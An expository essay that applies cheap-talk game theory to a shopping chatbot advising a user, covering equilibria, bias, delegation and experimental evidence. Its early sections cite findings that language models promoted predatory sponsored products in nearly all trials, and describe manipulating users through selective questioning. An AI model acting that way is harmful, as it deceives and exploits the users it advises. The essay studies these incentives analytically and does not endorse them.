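# Cheap talk between a language model and its user: sender-receiver games applied to chatbots

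## The game and what its parts stand for in a chat

A sender-receiver game is a mathematical model of advice. The sender knows something that bears on a decision, and the receiver makes the decision relying only on what the sender says. Crawford and Sobel (1982) gave the game its standard form in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In that form, the receiver's action determines how well both parties do, though they may want somewhat different things. Economists have since applied the game to bargaining and politics. When a language model advises a user, the model is the sender and the user is the receiver.

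### A laptop and its seller

In one example, a retailer's website has a shopping assistant built on a language model. A user describes what she does with a computer and asks whether a particular expensive laptop is right for her. The assistant has the specifications, the reviews and her description, and we assume it can tell how well the laptop fits her needs, which she can't tell herself. The retailer makes more money on more expensive models.

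The *state*, written θ, is the information that the assistant has and the user lacks, which here is how well the laptop suits her. The *message* is the assistant's reply. The *action* is the user's choice to buy the laptop or leave it. Each party has a *payoff*, a number that ranks the outcomes for that party. The user's payoff is high if she buys a machine that suits her and low if she pays for one that does not. The assistant's payoff represents whatever its operator has set it up to achieve, here the retailer's margin. Saying that the assistant "wants" a sale means only that its payoff is higher when a sale happens. The report discusses later whether a trained model has aims in any fuller sense.

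In the standard version, θ is a number between 0 and 1, such as how powerful a machine the user needs, and the action is how powerful a machine she buys. Her best action is θ, but the assistant prefers θ + b, a slightly more powerful machine than she needs. The distance b is the sender's *bias*.

Not every assistant has a bias of this kind. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveys the platforms' own documentation and finds them cautious about advertising. OpenAI tests ads below ChatGPT's responses for some users of its Free and Go plans, and Anthropic states that advertisers will not influence what Claude answers. If these descriptions are accurate, the answers themselves are free of the advertisers' interests. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant has no reason to favour one merchant's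 revenue, and that brands wanting to turn visitors into buyers need a separate agent with an openly commercial role (the laptop seller is one).

Some evidence suggests that models will take on this role. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), when the sponsored option was a predatory product, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted it in 200 of 200 trials, and ten open-source models did so in 958 of 1,000. The two OpenAI models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

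In the basic game the user has nothing to tell the assistant, but a real shopping assistant learns her needs by asking questions. The game covers only what happens after those questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes how a platform could exploit the questioning without making any false statements. The platform asks her mainly about the attribute on which its favoured product excels, and she answers truthfully. A recommender that follows the visible evidence then picks the wrong product, because nobody asked about the attribute she cares about more. The paper tests this on synthetic shoppers and makes no claim about real consumers' losses.

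### What makes the talk cheap

Farrell (1987) describes cheap talk as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. All three roughly hold for the laptop seller. "This one suits you" takes no more effort to generate than "this one does not", and neither sentence commits the assistant or the user to anything. The user also cannot check the claim before she decides.

In costly signalling, by contrast, how hard a message is to send depends on what the sender knows. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) retells Michael Spence's example, in which able workers get an education that less able workers would find too hard to get, so employers can infer ability from the degree. Sending a chatbot's sentence involves no such difficulty, so any credibility it has must come from the sender's interest in what the user does next.

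Cheap talk does not affect payoffs directly, but it can affect them indirectly because people respond to it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, therefore call it a verbal confusion to conclude that such talk is worthless. A misinformed listener does the wrong thing, and if the two parties' interests are close enough, that mistake hurts the speaker too. Even a speaker who lies whenever lying benefits them then has a reason to tell the truth.

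Cheap talk also differs from games in which the sender has *commitment*, meaning that it can fix its rule for messages before it learns the state, in a way the receiver can rely on. With commitment, the game becomes *Bayesian persuasion*. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* that more outcomes are then possible, because the sender no longer has to find each message worth sending once it knows the state. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) treat language models as senders. They argue that cheap talk is the right starting point because a model writes its advice after seeing the relevant input and cannot commit to an externally verified policy. This starting point is reasonable but open to dispute, since training fixes much of how a model answers before any user arrives.

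### Beliefs and equilibrium

The user's *prior* is how likely she thinks the laptop is to suit a person like her before the assistant replies, say 40 per cent. Her *posterior* is her belief after reading the reply. How far the reply moves her belief depends on the rule she thinks the assistant follows.

Suppose the assistant writes "it suits you" whenever the laptop suits the user, and half of the time when it does not. Of 100 users like her, 40 read the sentence when it is true and 30 read it when it is false, so the posterior probability that the laptop suits her is 40/70, or about 57 per cent. If the assistant instead writes the sentence to everybody, all 100 read it and the posterior is 40 per cent, the same as the prior. The same words are weaker evidence in the second case because the assistant writes them more often to users the laptop does not suit. Bayes' rule is the general form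 of this calculation.

An *equilibrium* consists of a rule for messages, a rule for actions and the receiver's beliefs, such that:

- in every state, the sender's message earns it the best payoff available, given how the receiver responds;
- after every message, the receiver's action is the best one given her beliefs;
- her beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from her prior and the sender's actual rule, for every message the sender ever uses.

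The textbook name is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Neither party can gain by changing its own rule while the other's stays put.

Game theorists call the sender in a given state a *type*. An assistant that knows the laptop suits the user is one type, and an assistant that knows it doesn't is another. The types are *pooling* if they send the same message, which tells the receiver nothing new, and *separating* if they send different messages, which lets her learn the state. With more than two states, messages can also reveal partial information about the state. The best-known case is Crawford and Sobel's *partition equilibrium*, in which the sender reveals only which interval θ lies in.

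### Two contracts

Suppose there are two states, "suits" and "does not suit", and two actions, "buy" and "leave". The user's prior probability that the laptop suits her is 40 per cent. She gains 1 if she buys it and it suits her, loses 1 if she buys it and it does not, and gets 0 if she leaves it. If she believes it suits her with probability p, her expected gain from buying is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. She therefore buys when p is above one half, and on her prior alone she would leave it.

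Suppose first that the retailer pays the assistant's operator a fee of 1 for each buyer who is satisfied a month later and charges it a penalty of 1 for each buyer who is not. Each cell lists the assistant's payoff first and the user's second.

| Satisfaction contract | Buy | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop suits | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Laptop does not suit | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the assistant reports the state truthfully and the user believes it. After "it suits you", her posterior that the laptop suits her is 1, and buying earns her 1 while leaving earns 0. After "it does not suit you", her posterior is 0, and leaving is better. If the laptop suits her, a lie loses the sale and lowers the assistant's payoff from 1 to 0. If it does not, a lie produces an unhappy buyer and lowers the assistant's payoff from 0 to −1. The assistant has no reason to lie in either state, so truth-telling is an equilibrium.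 On average, each party earns 0.4.

Wolitzky states more generally that, when the receiver has a single best action in each state, a fully revealing equilibrium exists if and only if no type of sender would prefer the response another type gets. In symbols, u<sub>S</sub>(a<sub>R</sub>(θ), θ) ≥ u<sub>S</sub>(a<sub>R</sub>(θ′), θ) for every pair of states θ and θ′, where u<sub>S</sub> is the sender's payoff and a<sub>R</sub>(θ) is the receiver's best action in state θ.

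Now change one number. The retailer pays a commission of 1 on every sale, whatever becomes of the buyer.

| Commission contract | Buy | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop suits | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Laptop does not suit | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) uses these payoffs in its seller-and-buyer game, for a good worth twice its price when its quality is high and nothing when it is low. The two parties in that paper play repeatedly, so reputation matters, while here they meet only once. Truth-telling fails the test because, if the user believed every "it suits you", an assistant with an unsuitable laptop would earn 1 by writing it and 0 by being honest.

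Nor does a cleverer code help. Suppose that two messages are in use and that one leads to a purchase more often than the other. The assistant prefers the more effective message in both states, so it never sends the weaker one, and the weaker one was not in use after all. Every message in use must therefore lead to a purchase with the same probability. That probability cannot be above zero. If it were, the user would have to think the chance of a good fit at least one half after every message, yet her posteriors must average out to her prior of 40 per cent. So she never buys, whatever the assistant writes. (It could still let slip some scrap of information too weak to change her mind, but the outcome would be no different.)

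The rule from the earlier calculation, truthful about good laptops and false about half of the bad ones, shows how the slide happens. A user who is told that the laptop suits her is 57 per cent sure that it does, which is enough to make her buy, so the assistant sells to 70 users in 100. But once users trust the recommendation enough to buy, the assistant can sell more by telling all 100 that the laptop suits them. Users then learn nothing from the recommendation and stop buying. Without commitment, the assistant cannot hold itself to the half-honest rule.

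The assistant loses as well as the user. If it could convince users that its advice was honest, it would sell 40 laptops per 100 visitors, all to people glad to have them. Instead it sells none. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a closely related game from Farrell, called "I Can't Tell You", in which one type of sender would like to reveal itself but cannot, because the other type always imitates it. If the user is more optimistic, only she loses. With a prior of 60 per cent, she buys regardless of the message, so the assistant always collects its commission, while her average payoff is 0.2 instead of the 0.6 she would get from honest advice.

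### Why babbling never goes away

Under the commission contract, the only equilibrium left is a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium. Suppose the user ignores the messages and takes the action that is best given her prior. The assistant's message then changes nothing, so the assistant does equally well with any rule for choosing messages, including one that is independent of the state. If the messages are independent of the state, Bayes' rule leaves the user's posterior equal to her prior, so she is right to ignore them.

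That argument doesn't depend on the assistant's contract, so babbling is also an equilibrium under the satisfaction contract, where both sides would gain from talking. Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium "absurd" in a game of that kind, because people who share a language do not treat plain words as noise when the speaker has no motive to mislead. Their objection is persuasive, but it relies on something outside the definition of equilibrium, which covers only whether a pattern of talk can sustain itself, not which pattern the players will follow.

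### What the classical theory takes for granted

Four assumptions do most of the work in these results, and each of them faces a test further on.

In the game, the receiver knows the sender's bias. Under the commission contract, the user protects herself because she knows how the retailer pays. If she mistook it for the satisfaction contract, she would believe "it suits you", the assistant would write that to everyone, and she would lose 0.2 on average. Real users may not know who earns what from a recommendation, or what to do about it. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a thirty-token request for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open-source models and to zero in the OpenAI models, but this helps only users who know to ask.

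In the game, both parties reason strategically. The assistant sends whatever message best serves its interests, and the user works out which messages the assistant has an incentive to send. Farrell and Rabin concede in a footnote that people seem to lie less, and question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. A sender may bear a *lying cost*, a loss from lying that doesn't depend on what the receiver does. A receiver may be *credulous*, meaning that they take messages at face value.

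The game assumes that the sender's aims are stable. The argument against truth-telling under the commission contract holds only if the assistant consistently prefers a sale in both states, however the user phrases her question. A human salesman on commission comes close to this. Whether a language model does is an open question, and experimenters usually supply the aim themselves. Hasani Balyani and colleagues, for example, give the model the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and see what it writes.

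Finally, messages in the basic model get their meaning only from how they are used in equilibrium. As Sobel notes, they have no external meaning, unlike the sentences of a natural language. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who wants to be placed according to her ability. It is an equilibrium for her to say "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, provided the employer understands the code. A chatbot and its user, however, already share a language. The model has learned English from text that other people wrote, and the user reads "it suits you" as a claim that it suits her before she asks why the assistant might want her to think so.

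## The Crawford-Sobel result, step by step

Under the satisfaction contract the assistant tells the user everything she needs to know, and under the commission contract nothing it writes can help her. Thomas Schelling had noted by 1960 that cheap talk works differently when interests coincide and when they conflict, and according to Wolitzky, thinking about the cases in between led to Crawford and Sobel's paper. In much commercial advice, interests partly coincide and partly conflict. A retailer that earns more on stronger laptops may still not want to sell a workstation to someone who only writes letters, because she will return it.

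### The uniform-quadratic model

As before, the user buys a laptop of power a and needs one of power θ, which runs from 0 for the weakest laptop in the shop to 1 for the strongest. Before the assistant replies, she thinks every value of θ is equally likely, hence "uniform" in the name. Her loss is (a − θ)² and the assistant's is (a − θ − b)², where the bias b is above 0 and both parties know it. Each wants a small loss. Because the losses are squared, doubling a mismatch quadruples the loss.

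With these losses, the user does best to buy the expected value of θ given what she knows. If she knows nothing, she buys 0.5, and if she learns only that θ lies between two numbers, she buys their midpoint.

### Why the whole truth does not survive

Suppose the assistant states θ exactly and the user buys what it states. If b = 0.12 and a user needs 0.40, the assistant would like her to buy 0.52 and can get her to do so by writing "0.52". It has the same reason to add 0.12 for nearly every other user. Once users know this, they subtract 0.12, but then the assistant can write "0.64" to get the same purchase of 0.52, and users have to subtract more.

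Under any code that lets the user work out θ exactly, an assistant that sees θ can send the message meant for θ + b, and she will buy the laptop the assistant prefers. So full revelation is not an equilibrium for any bias b above zero.

The argument needs a continuous state. Wolitzky gives an example with only four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. A sender in state 0 gains by claiming the state is 1/4, because that leaves the outcome 1/16 from its ideal instead of 3/16. If the bias were below 1/8, the same lie would leave the outcome further from the sender's ideal than the truth would, so the sender would be honest. With a continuous state, some lie is always small enough to be worth telling, unless the messages are coarse.

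### From coarse messages to intervals

Let a and a′ be any two laptops that users sometimes buy in a given equilibrium, with a the weaker. The assistant prefers whichever is closer to θ + b, so it is indifferent only at the state θ* where θ* + b is halfway between them. It prefers a below θ* and a′ above it. The states that lead to any one purchase therefore form an interval, so every equilibrium is a partition equilibrium.

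The purchases must also be a minimum distance apart. A user who buys a has learned that her need is at most θ*, so a is at most θ*. The halfway point between a and a′ is θ* + b, which is at least b above a, so a′ is at least 2b above a. Only a finite number of purchases can therefore fit between 0 and 1.

Write the boundaries of the intervals as 0 = t<sub>0</sub> < t<sub>1</sub> < … < t<sub>N</sub> = 1. At a boundary t<sub>i</sub>, the assistant must be indifferent between the midpoint of the interval below and the midpoint of the interval above:

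t<sub>i</sub> + b = ½ [ (t<sub>i−1</sub> + t<sub>i</sub>)/2 + (t<sub>i</sub> + t<sub>i+1</sub>)/2 ]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

t<sub>i+1</sub> − t<sub>i</sub> = (t<sub>i</sub> − t<sub>i−1</sub>) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so the assistant's advice becomes less precise as the user's needs grow. The longer intervals deter exaggeration because placing a user one interval too high would lead her to buy a much more powerful laptop than the one that maximizes the assistant's payoff.

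If the lowest interval has length ℓ, the N intervals have lengths ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on, and they must add up to 1. The sum is Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), so

ℓ = [1 − 2bN(N − 1)] / N.

This is positive only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. Solving for N, the largest number of intervals that fits is

N* = ⌈ −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b) ⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals, 0.04 allows four, 0.08 three and 0.12 two (Hasani Balyani and colleagues use these four values in their tests of language models). At b = 1/4 the formula gives one interval, which is babbling, and the same holds for every larger bias. Yet at b = 1/4 the two parties still agree on a good deal. Both want a user with greater needs to have a stronger laptop, and the assistant still cannot tell her anything useful.

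### A bias of 0.12

With b = 0.12 and two intervals, ℓ = (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26. The intervals are [0, 0.26] and [0.26, 1], and the user buys the midpoint of the one indicated, 0.13 or 0.63. The assistant in effect sends one of two messages, "a basic machine will do" or "you need a powerful one". At the boundary, the assistant's preferred purchase is 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both 0.13 and 0.63.

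For a user who needs 0.20, the assistant's ideal purchase is 0.32. The only possible purchases are 0.13 and 0.63, and 0.13 is closer to that ideal, so the assistant tells her that a basic machine will do. For a user who needs 0.30, the ideal is 0.42, which is closer to 0.63. The assistant therefore recommends the powerful machine, and she ends up with more than twice the power she needs.

The user who needs 0.95 also buys 0.63. Both she and the assistant would prefer something stronger, but she would not believe the assistant if it said so, because if some sentence made users buy 0.95, the assistant would also use it on a user who needs only 0.70.

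A user who buys the midpoint of an interval of length ℓ has an average squared error of ℓ²/12. Weighting the two intervals by their lengths gives her average loss, (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. Her errors average zero within each interval, so the assistant's average loss exceeds hers by b², or 0.0144.

| Outcome at b = 0.12 | User's loss | Assistant's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant truthful, user believes it | 0 | 0.014 |
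| Two intervals | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Babbling | 0.083 | 0.098 |

In the best equilibrium, the assistant loses more than three times as much as it would if it were truthful and users believed it. Users correctly allow for its bias, so it gains nothing on average from their ignorance, and the lost information lowers its payoff as much as theirs. As under the commission contract, the assistant would do better if it could commit to honesty, but once it has seen θ, it always has a reason to exaggerate slightly to a user who trusts it.

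This conclusion holds only if the user discounts what she reads. A credulous user would buy the θ + b the assistant recommends, and the assistant's loss would be zero.

### The general theorem and its proof

The uniform prior and the squared losses keep the arithmetic short, but the partition result does not depend on them. Crawford and Sobel proved it for any prior with a well-behaved density and for a broad class of preferences. Each party's payoff must curve downwards around a single best action, both must want higher actions in higher states, and the sender's best action must exceed the receiver's by at least some fixed margin in every state. Then:

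- every equilibrium is a partition equilibrium;
- there is a largest possible number of intervals, N*;
- for every whole number from 1 to N*, there is at least one equilibrium with that many intervals.

Indifference at the boundaries still determines where the intervals begin and end, but the rule that each interval is 4b longer than the last holds only in the uniform-quadratic case. The theorem also assumes that the state and the action are single numbers. When a need has several dimensions, an assistant can sometimes convey more.

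The theorem is correct, but economists relied on it for nearly forty years before anyone published a correction to its proof. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, gave a counter-example to some statements in the proof and supplied a correct version. Wolitzky places the error in the argument for the last item on the list, that if N intervals are possible then N − 1 are too. In the uniform-quadratic case that step is immediate, because if 2bN(N − 1) is below 1 for some N, it is below 1 for every smaller N.

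### Which equilibrium to expect

At b = 0.12 the theorem allows two equilibrium outcomes, babbling and the pair of intervals, and at b = 0.01 it allows seven. Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to concentrate on the equilibrium with the most intervals. In the uniform-quadratic case both parties prefer it on average, because the assistant's average loss is always the user's plus b², so the equilibrium that is best for one is also best for the other.

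Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this reason compelling, because the assistant already knows θ when it writes, and in some states it does better under babbling. For example, if a user needs 0.38, the assistant wants her to buy 0.50. She buys exactly that if she ignores the assistant, but she buys 0.63 in the two-interval equilibrium.

The usual methods for discarding implausible equilibria can't rule out babbling. They restrict what the receiver may believe after a message that no sender would send in equilibrium. But since the choice of message doesn't directly affect the assistant's payoff, a babbling assistant can choose at random among all available messages, and then no message is unexpected.

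Farrell's way round this is to assume that an unused message with a plain meaning always exists. If the types that would gain from the receiver believing the message are exactly the types it describes, she should believe it, and the equilibrium fails. Babbling at b = 0.12 fails in this way. Suppose the user is about to buy 0.50 and the assistant writes "you need less than 0.17". If she believes it, she buys about 0.09, which the assistant prefers to 0.50 exactly when the sentence is true. The two-interval equilibrium also fails, because "you need more than 0.59" passes the same test there. Chen and colleagues point out that whenever the uniform-quadratic model has more than one equilibrium outcome, none of them meets Farrell's criterion.

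Their own condition is weaker and applies only to the lowest state. An equilibrium satisfies *no incentive to separate*, or NITS, if the sender in that state does at least as well as it would by proving what the state is. Suppose the user needs 0 and the assistant wants her to buy 0.12. Under babbling she buys 0.50, and the assistant would rather prove her need and have her buy 0, so babbling fails the condition. With two intervals she buys 0.13, which is almost ideal for the assistant and better than the 0 she would buy if it proved her need, so this equilibrium satisfies NITS.

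The uniform-quadratic case shows why only the equilibrium with the most intervals satisfies NITS. In the lowest state the assistant wants b and gets ℓ/2, while proving the state would get it 0. It has no reason to do so if ℓ/2 is no further from b than 0 is, which means ℓ ≤ 4b. Substituting the formula for ℓ gives 2bN(N + 1) ≥ 1, which holds exactly when N + 1 intervals do not fit.

Chen and colleagues prove the same for all preferences and priors that meet a regularity condition. The condition is that if two sequences of boundaries start at 0 and follow the indifference rule, the one with the longer first interval has the higher value at every later boundary. When this fails, more than one equilibrium can satisfy NITS. In their discrete example, where needs of 0, 1/2 and 1 are equally likely and the bias is below 1/4, NITS is satisfied both by full honesty and by an equilibrium that lumps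 the two higher needs together.

NITS is appealing because an assistant that leans towards stronger machines usually wants to overstate needs, so a user has less reason to doubt it when it says that the cheapest laptop will do. Chen and colleagues support this intuition by changing the game slightly. In one version, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver takes messages literally. In another, the sender faces a small penalty for lying. As these changes shrink to nothing, the equilibria of the altered games approach ones that satisfy NITS, provided that the sender's messages never fall as the state rises (and, with lying penalties, that the receiver's actions never fall as the message rises). In a finite version with occasional honest senders and literal receivers, dropping this condition brings back every equilibrium of the original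 game. Chen and colleagues do not know what happens without it when lying is penalised.

Some chatbots seem to be honest senders and some users seem to be literal readers, so the argument is more convincing here than in a game between two hard bargainers. But the argument is about very small departures from strategic play, and with chatbots the departures may be large.

Kartik and Sobel (2010), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, usually reach the same equilibrium by a different method. They consider only sender rules in which the message rises with the state, then repeatedly eliminate strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Their senders also inflate their language, using only relatively high messages. A shopping assistant of this kind might call weak laptops "good" and strong ones "outstanding" and never use a milder word, but a user who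 knew this would lose no information.

### Handing over the decision

Instead of asking for advice, the user could let the assistant buy the laptop for her. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares these two arrangements for a principal and a better-informed agent. Dessein found that the principal does better to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

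If the user lets the assistant decide, it chooses θ + b in every state. Her loss is then always b², and the assistant's is zero. At b = 0.12 she loses 0.014, compared with 0.035 under the best advice, so both are better off than when the assistant only advises.

Delegation beats every informative equilibrium of the uniform-quadratic model. With N intervals, the user's average loss works out as

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

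For N = 2 this is 1/48 + b², which is more than the b² the user loses by delegating. For N of 3 or more, the second term alone exceeds b². If the user ignores all advice, she loses 1/12, or about 0.083, so delegating is also better than deciding alone until b reaches about 0.289.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | User's loss with the best advice | User's loss if she delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
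| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

For small biases, the loss from taking advice is close to b/3, while the loss from delegating is b². At a bias of 0.01, a user who asks for advice loses about 33 times as much as one who lets the assistant decide. Nearly all of her loss comes from the vagueness needed to keep the assistant honest, and very little from its slightly different taste in laptops. At b = 0.25, delegation still helps her, although no advice can.

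Delegation works only if the user cannot take the decision back. If the assistant picks a laptop of power 0.52, a user who knows the bias can infer that she needs 0.40, and she will want to swap. An assistant that expected the swap would pick something stronger, which would return them to the cheap-talk game. Dessein finds that even keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The user also has to be right about b, because her loss from delegating is the square of the true bias, which may be larger than she supposes.

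Delegation does not beat every way of getting advice, either. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears a junior official's information through a senior official whose bias is opposite to the junior's. The senior official filters what he passes on, which weakens the junior's incentive to distort. For some degrees of misalignment, the minister then does better by keeping the decision than by delegating it.

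## Questions with many dimensions and talk over many turns

So far the assistant has sent one message about one number. Chat questions are rarely that narrow. A user might ask which of two laptops to buy or request forty lines of code, and she can write again after reading the reply.

### Ranking two laptops

Under the commission contract, nothing the assistant wrote about a single laptop could help the user, because the assistant gained from a sale in every state. Suppose the shop stocks a second laptop at the same price, and the assistant earns the same commission on either. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) show in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that the assistant can then credibly tell her which is better.

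In Wolitzky's numerical version, each laptop is worth between 0 and 1 to the user, with every value equally likely and the two values independent. The assistant knows both values. Keeping her money is also worth between 0 and 1 to her, which she knows and the assistant does not. Without advice, she expects 0.5 from either laptop and buys one half of the time. If the assistant truthfully names the better one, she expects 2/3 from it and 1/3 from the other, so she buys with probability 2/3. She would also buy with probability 2/3 if the assistant named the worse one, so it gains nothing by lying. Truthful advice raises her average payoff from 0.625 to 0.722.

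The ranking is credible because praise for one laptop lowers her opinion of the other. She can learn how the two compare but not whether both are poor, since the assistant would always deny it.

The sender need not care equally about both options. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example is a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are and gains viewers when the audience thinks either one is serious. The first scandal might be worth four times as much to the network as the second. The possible pairs of seriousness levels form a square, which a straight line through the centre divides in two, and the network announces which side the true pair is on. Turning the line through half a circle swaps the two sides and so reverses the network's preference between the two messages, which means that at some angle in between the network must be indifferent.

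If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, this happens when the line has a slope of about 0.36. A message that plays up the first scandal then moves the audience's estimates from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.56 and 0.26, and one that plays up the second moves them to 0.44 and 0.74. The network's payoff is four times the first estimate plus the second, so both pairs are worth 2.5 to it. The network would most like to play up the first scandal, but doing so raises the audience's estimate of that scandal by only 0.06.

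The same argument works for two or more dimensions and any continuous sender payoff that depends only on the receiver's estimates. When the payoff is a weighted sum, as the network's is, the sender can keep subdividing and reveal almost everything on all dimensions but one. Whether the sender gains by talking depends on the shape of its payoff. A shop needs the user to like only one of its laptops, so it gains from replacing two middling opinions with a high one and a low one. A sender that does best when opinions are middling on everything would rather stay silent.

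The user must know the assistant's aims, and those aims must not depend on the state. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that small departures from these conditions do little damage. For example, the sender can still convey some information if the chance that its aims differ from those the receiver expects is small enough.

Wolitzky raises a different doubt, which is that an indifferent assistant has no more reason to tell the truth than to lie, so any slight preference of its own could determine what it writes. An assistant that slightly prefers whichever laptop the catalogue lists first might recommend that one to everybody. With equal commissions, even a small dislike of lying would solve the problem, because the assistant would then strictly prefer honesty.

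### Unequal commissions in the laboratory

Chung and Harbaugh tested recommendations of this kind on people in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*. In their game, only one of two projects, A or B, is good, and each is equally likely to be. An adviser knows which one is good and recommends A or B to a client. The client can choose either project or an outside option whose value only she knows.

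Suppose a good project is worth 1 to the client and a bad one 0, the outside option is equally likely to be worth anything in between, and the adviser earns 1.5 if she takes A and 1 if she takes B. If clients believed every recommendation, the adviser would always recommend A. In equilibrium it recommends A in half of the cases where B is better. A recommendation of A is then right two times in three, and clients accept it two times in three. The adviser expects 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 from recommending A, the same as from recommending B, which clients always accept. If the fee for A were twice the fee for B, the adviser would recommend A every time and clients would learn nothing. (That breakdown comes from having only two states. With a richer set of states, some comparison stays credible however unequal the fees are.)

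The experiment took place at Indiana University in 2011, in four sessions with ten students as consultants and ten as clients. A good project paid the client $10, a bad one paid nothing, and the outside option paid between $0 and $10. The same students played ten rounds under each of four sets of payoffs, with a new partner every round:

- *Equal fees*: the consultant earned $8 from either project.
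- *Higher fee for A*: the consultant earned $10 from A and $5 from B.
- *Hidden fees*: each consultant was equally likely to have the equal or the unequal fees, and the client did not know which.
- *Client favours A*: the fees were equal, but a good B paid the client only $5.

The results for the last five rounds of each were:

| Payoffs | A recommended when B was better | B recommended when A was better | A accepted | B accepted |
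|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fees | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| Higher fee for A | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Hidden fees | 33% | 35% | 52% | 72% |
| Client favours A | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

When the fees were equal, clients accepted 79 per cent of recommendations, compared with the 50 per cent that theory predicts without advice. Doubling the fee for A relative to B led to more false recommendations of A, but the rate stayed far below the 100 per cent that theory predicts for people who do not mind lying. Clients overreacted to the unequal fees. They accepted only 45 per cent of recommendations of A, although these were right 68 per cent of the time given how often consultants lied.

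When fees were hidden, consultants with the higher fee for A falsely recommended A 56 per cent of the time. Those with equal fees falsely recommended B 51 per cent of the time, because clients suspected any recommendation of A and were readier to accept B. Clients seem not to have noticed that consultants were doing this, since they accepted B slightly more often than its record justified. If shopping assistants respond to the same incentive, secret commissions could distort the advice even of an assistant that earns the same on every laptop.

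Consultants recommended A too often when the client already favoured it, even though their fees were equal. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) attribute this to the client's outside option, because the adviser recommends whatever is most likely to stop the client from walking away.

Chung and Harbaugh calculate that both sides would have earned more if consultants had been honest and clients had responded accordingly. Clients would have averaged $37.50 instead of about $27, and consultants $29.25 instead of about $22. The evidence is modest. Students in the same session influence one another, so Chung and Harbaugh count each of the four sessions as one observation. The payoffs also came in the same order in every session, so some of the changes may reflect learning.

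### Senders who want the same thing in every state

In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) work out how much a sender can gain from cheap talk when its aims do not depend on the state. A rule for releasing information, even one the sender would not stick to, guarantees the sender the payoff from its least profitable message. According to the paper's 2018 draft, a sender can earn a given payoff better than that from silence in some equilibrium if and only if some rule guarantees at least that payoff. The sender does this by making its more profitable messages less informative, until they earn no more than the least profitable one.

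An example from Wolitzky, adapted to the laptop shop, shows how this works. The user needs either a basic laptop or a powerful one, with equal probability. The assistant earns 1 if she buys the basic one and 2 if she buys the powerful one. She gains 1/3 from the right laptop, loses 1 from the wrong one and gets 0 if she leaves, so she buys a laptop only if she is at least 75 per cent sure that it is the right one. Without advice, she leaves.

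Full honesty would earn the assistant 1 from users with basic needs and 2 from the rest, so it guarantees at least 1. Honesty is not an equilibrium, because if users trusted the assistant, it would tell everybody to buy the powerful laptop. But the assistant can still earn 1 in an equilibrium where it recommends the powerful laptop to every user who needs it and to one third of those who do not. A user who reads that recommendation is 75 per cent sure it is right, so she is indifferent between buying and not buying, and she buys half of the time. The assistant's expected payoff from her is ½ × 2 = 1. A user who reads "basic" is certain it is right and buys, which also earns the assistant 1.

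No equilibrium earns the assistant more than 1. To guarantee more, every message would have to leave the user at least 75 per cent sure that she needs the powerful laptop, which is impossible because her beliefs must average 50 per cent. With commitment, the assistant could use the same rule and have every user who reads "powerful" buy, which would raise its average to 5/3.

In the earlier case of a single laptop and a prior of 40 per cent, no rule could guarantee the assistant more than zero, so it sold nothing.

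### Advice the user cannot adjust

In the uniform-quadratic model, a user who knows which laptop the assistant wants her to buy can subtract the bias to work out which is best for her. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) studies decisions in which she cannot do this.

In the simplest example, the options are whole numbers. The assistant's favourite is some number n, which misses the user's ideal outcome by b. Exactly one of n + 1 and n + 2 gives her ideal outcome, and every other option misses it by 100b. If the assistant recommends n, she knows that one of the next two options is ideal, but not which. With squared losses, a wrong guess gives her a loss of 10,000b² instead of b², so she would need to be more than 99.99 per cent sure before departing from the advice. She follows it, and the assistant has no reason to misreport because it gets the option it would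 have chosen itself.

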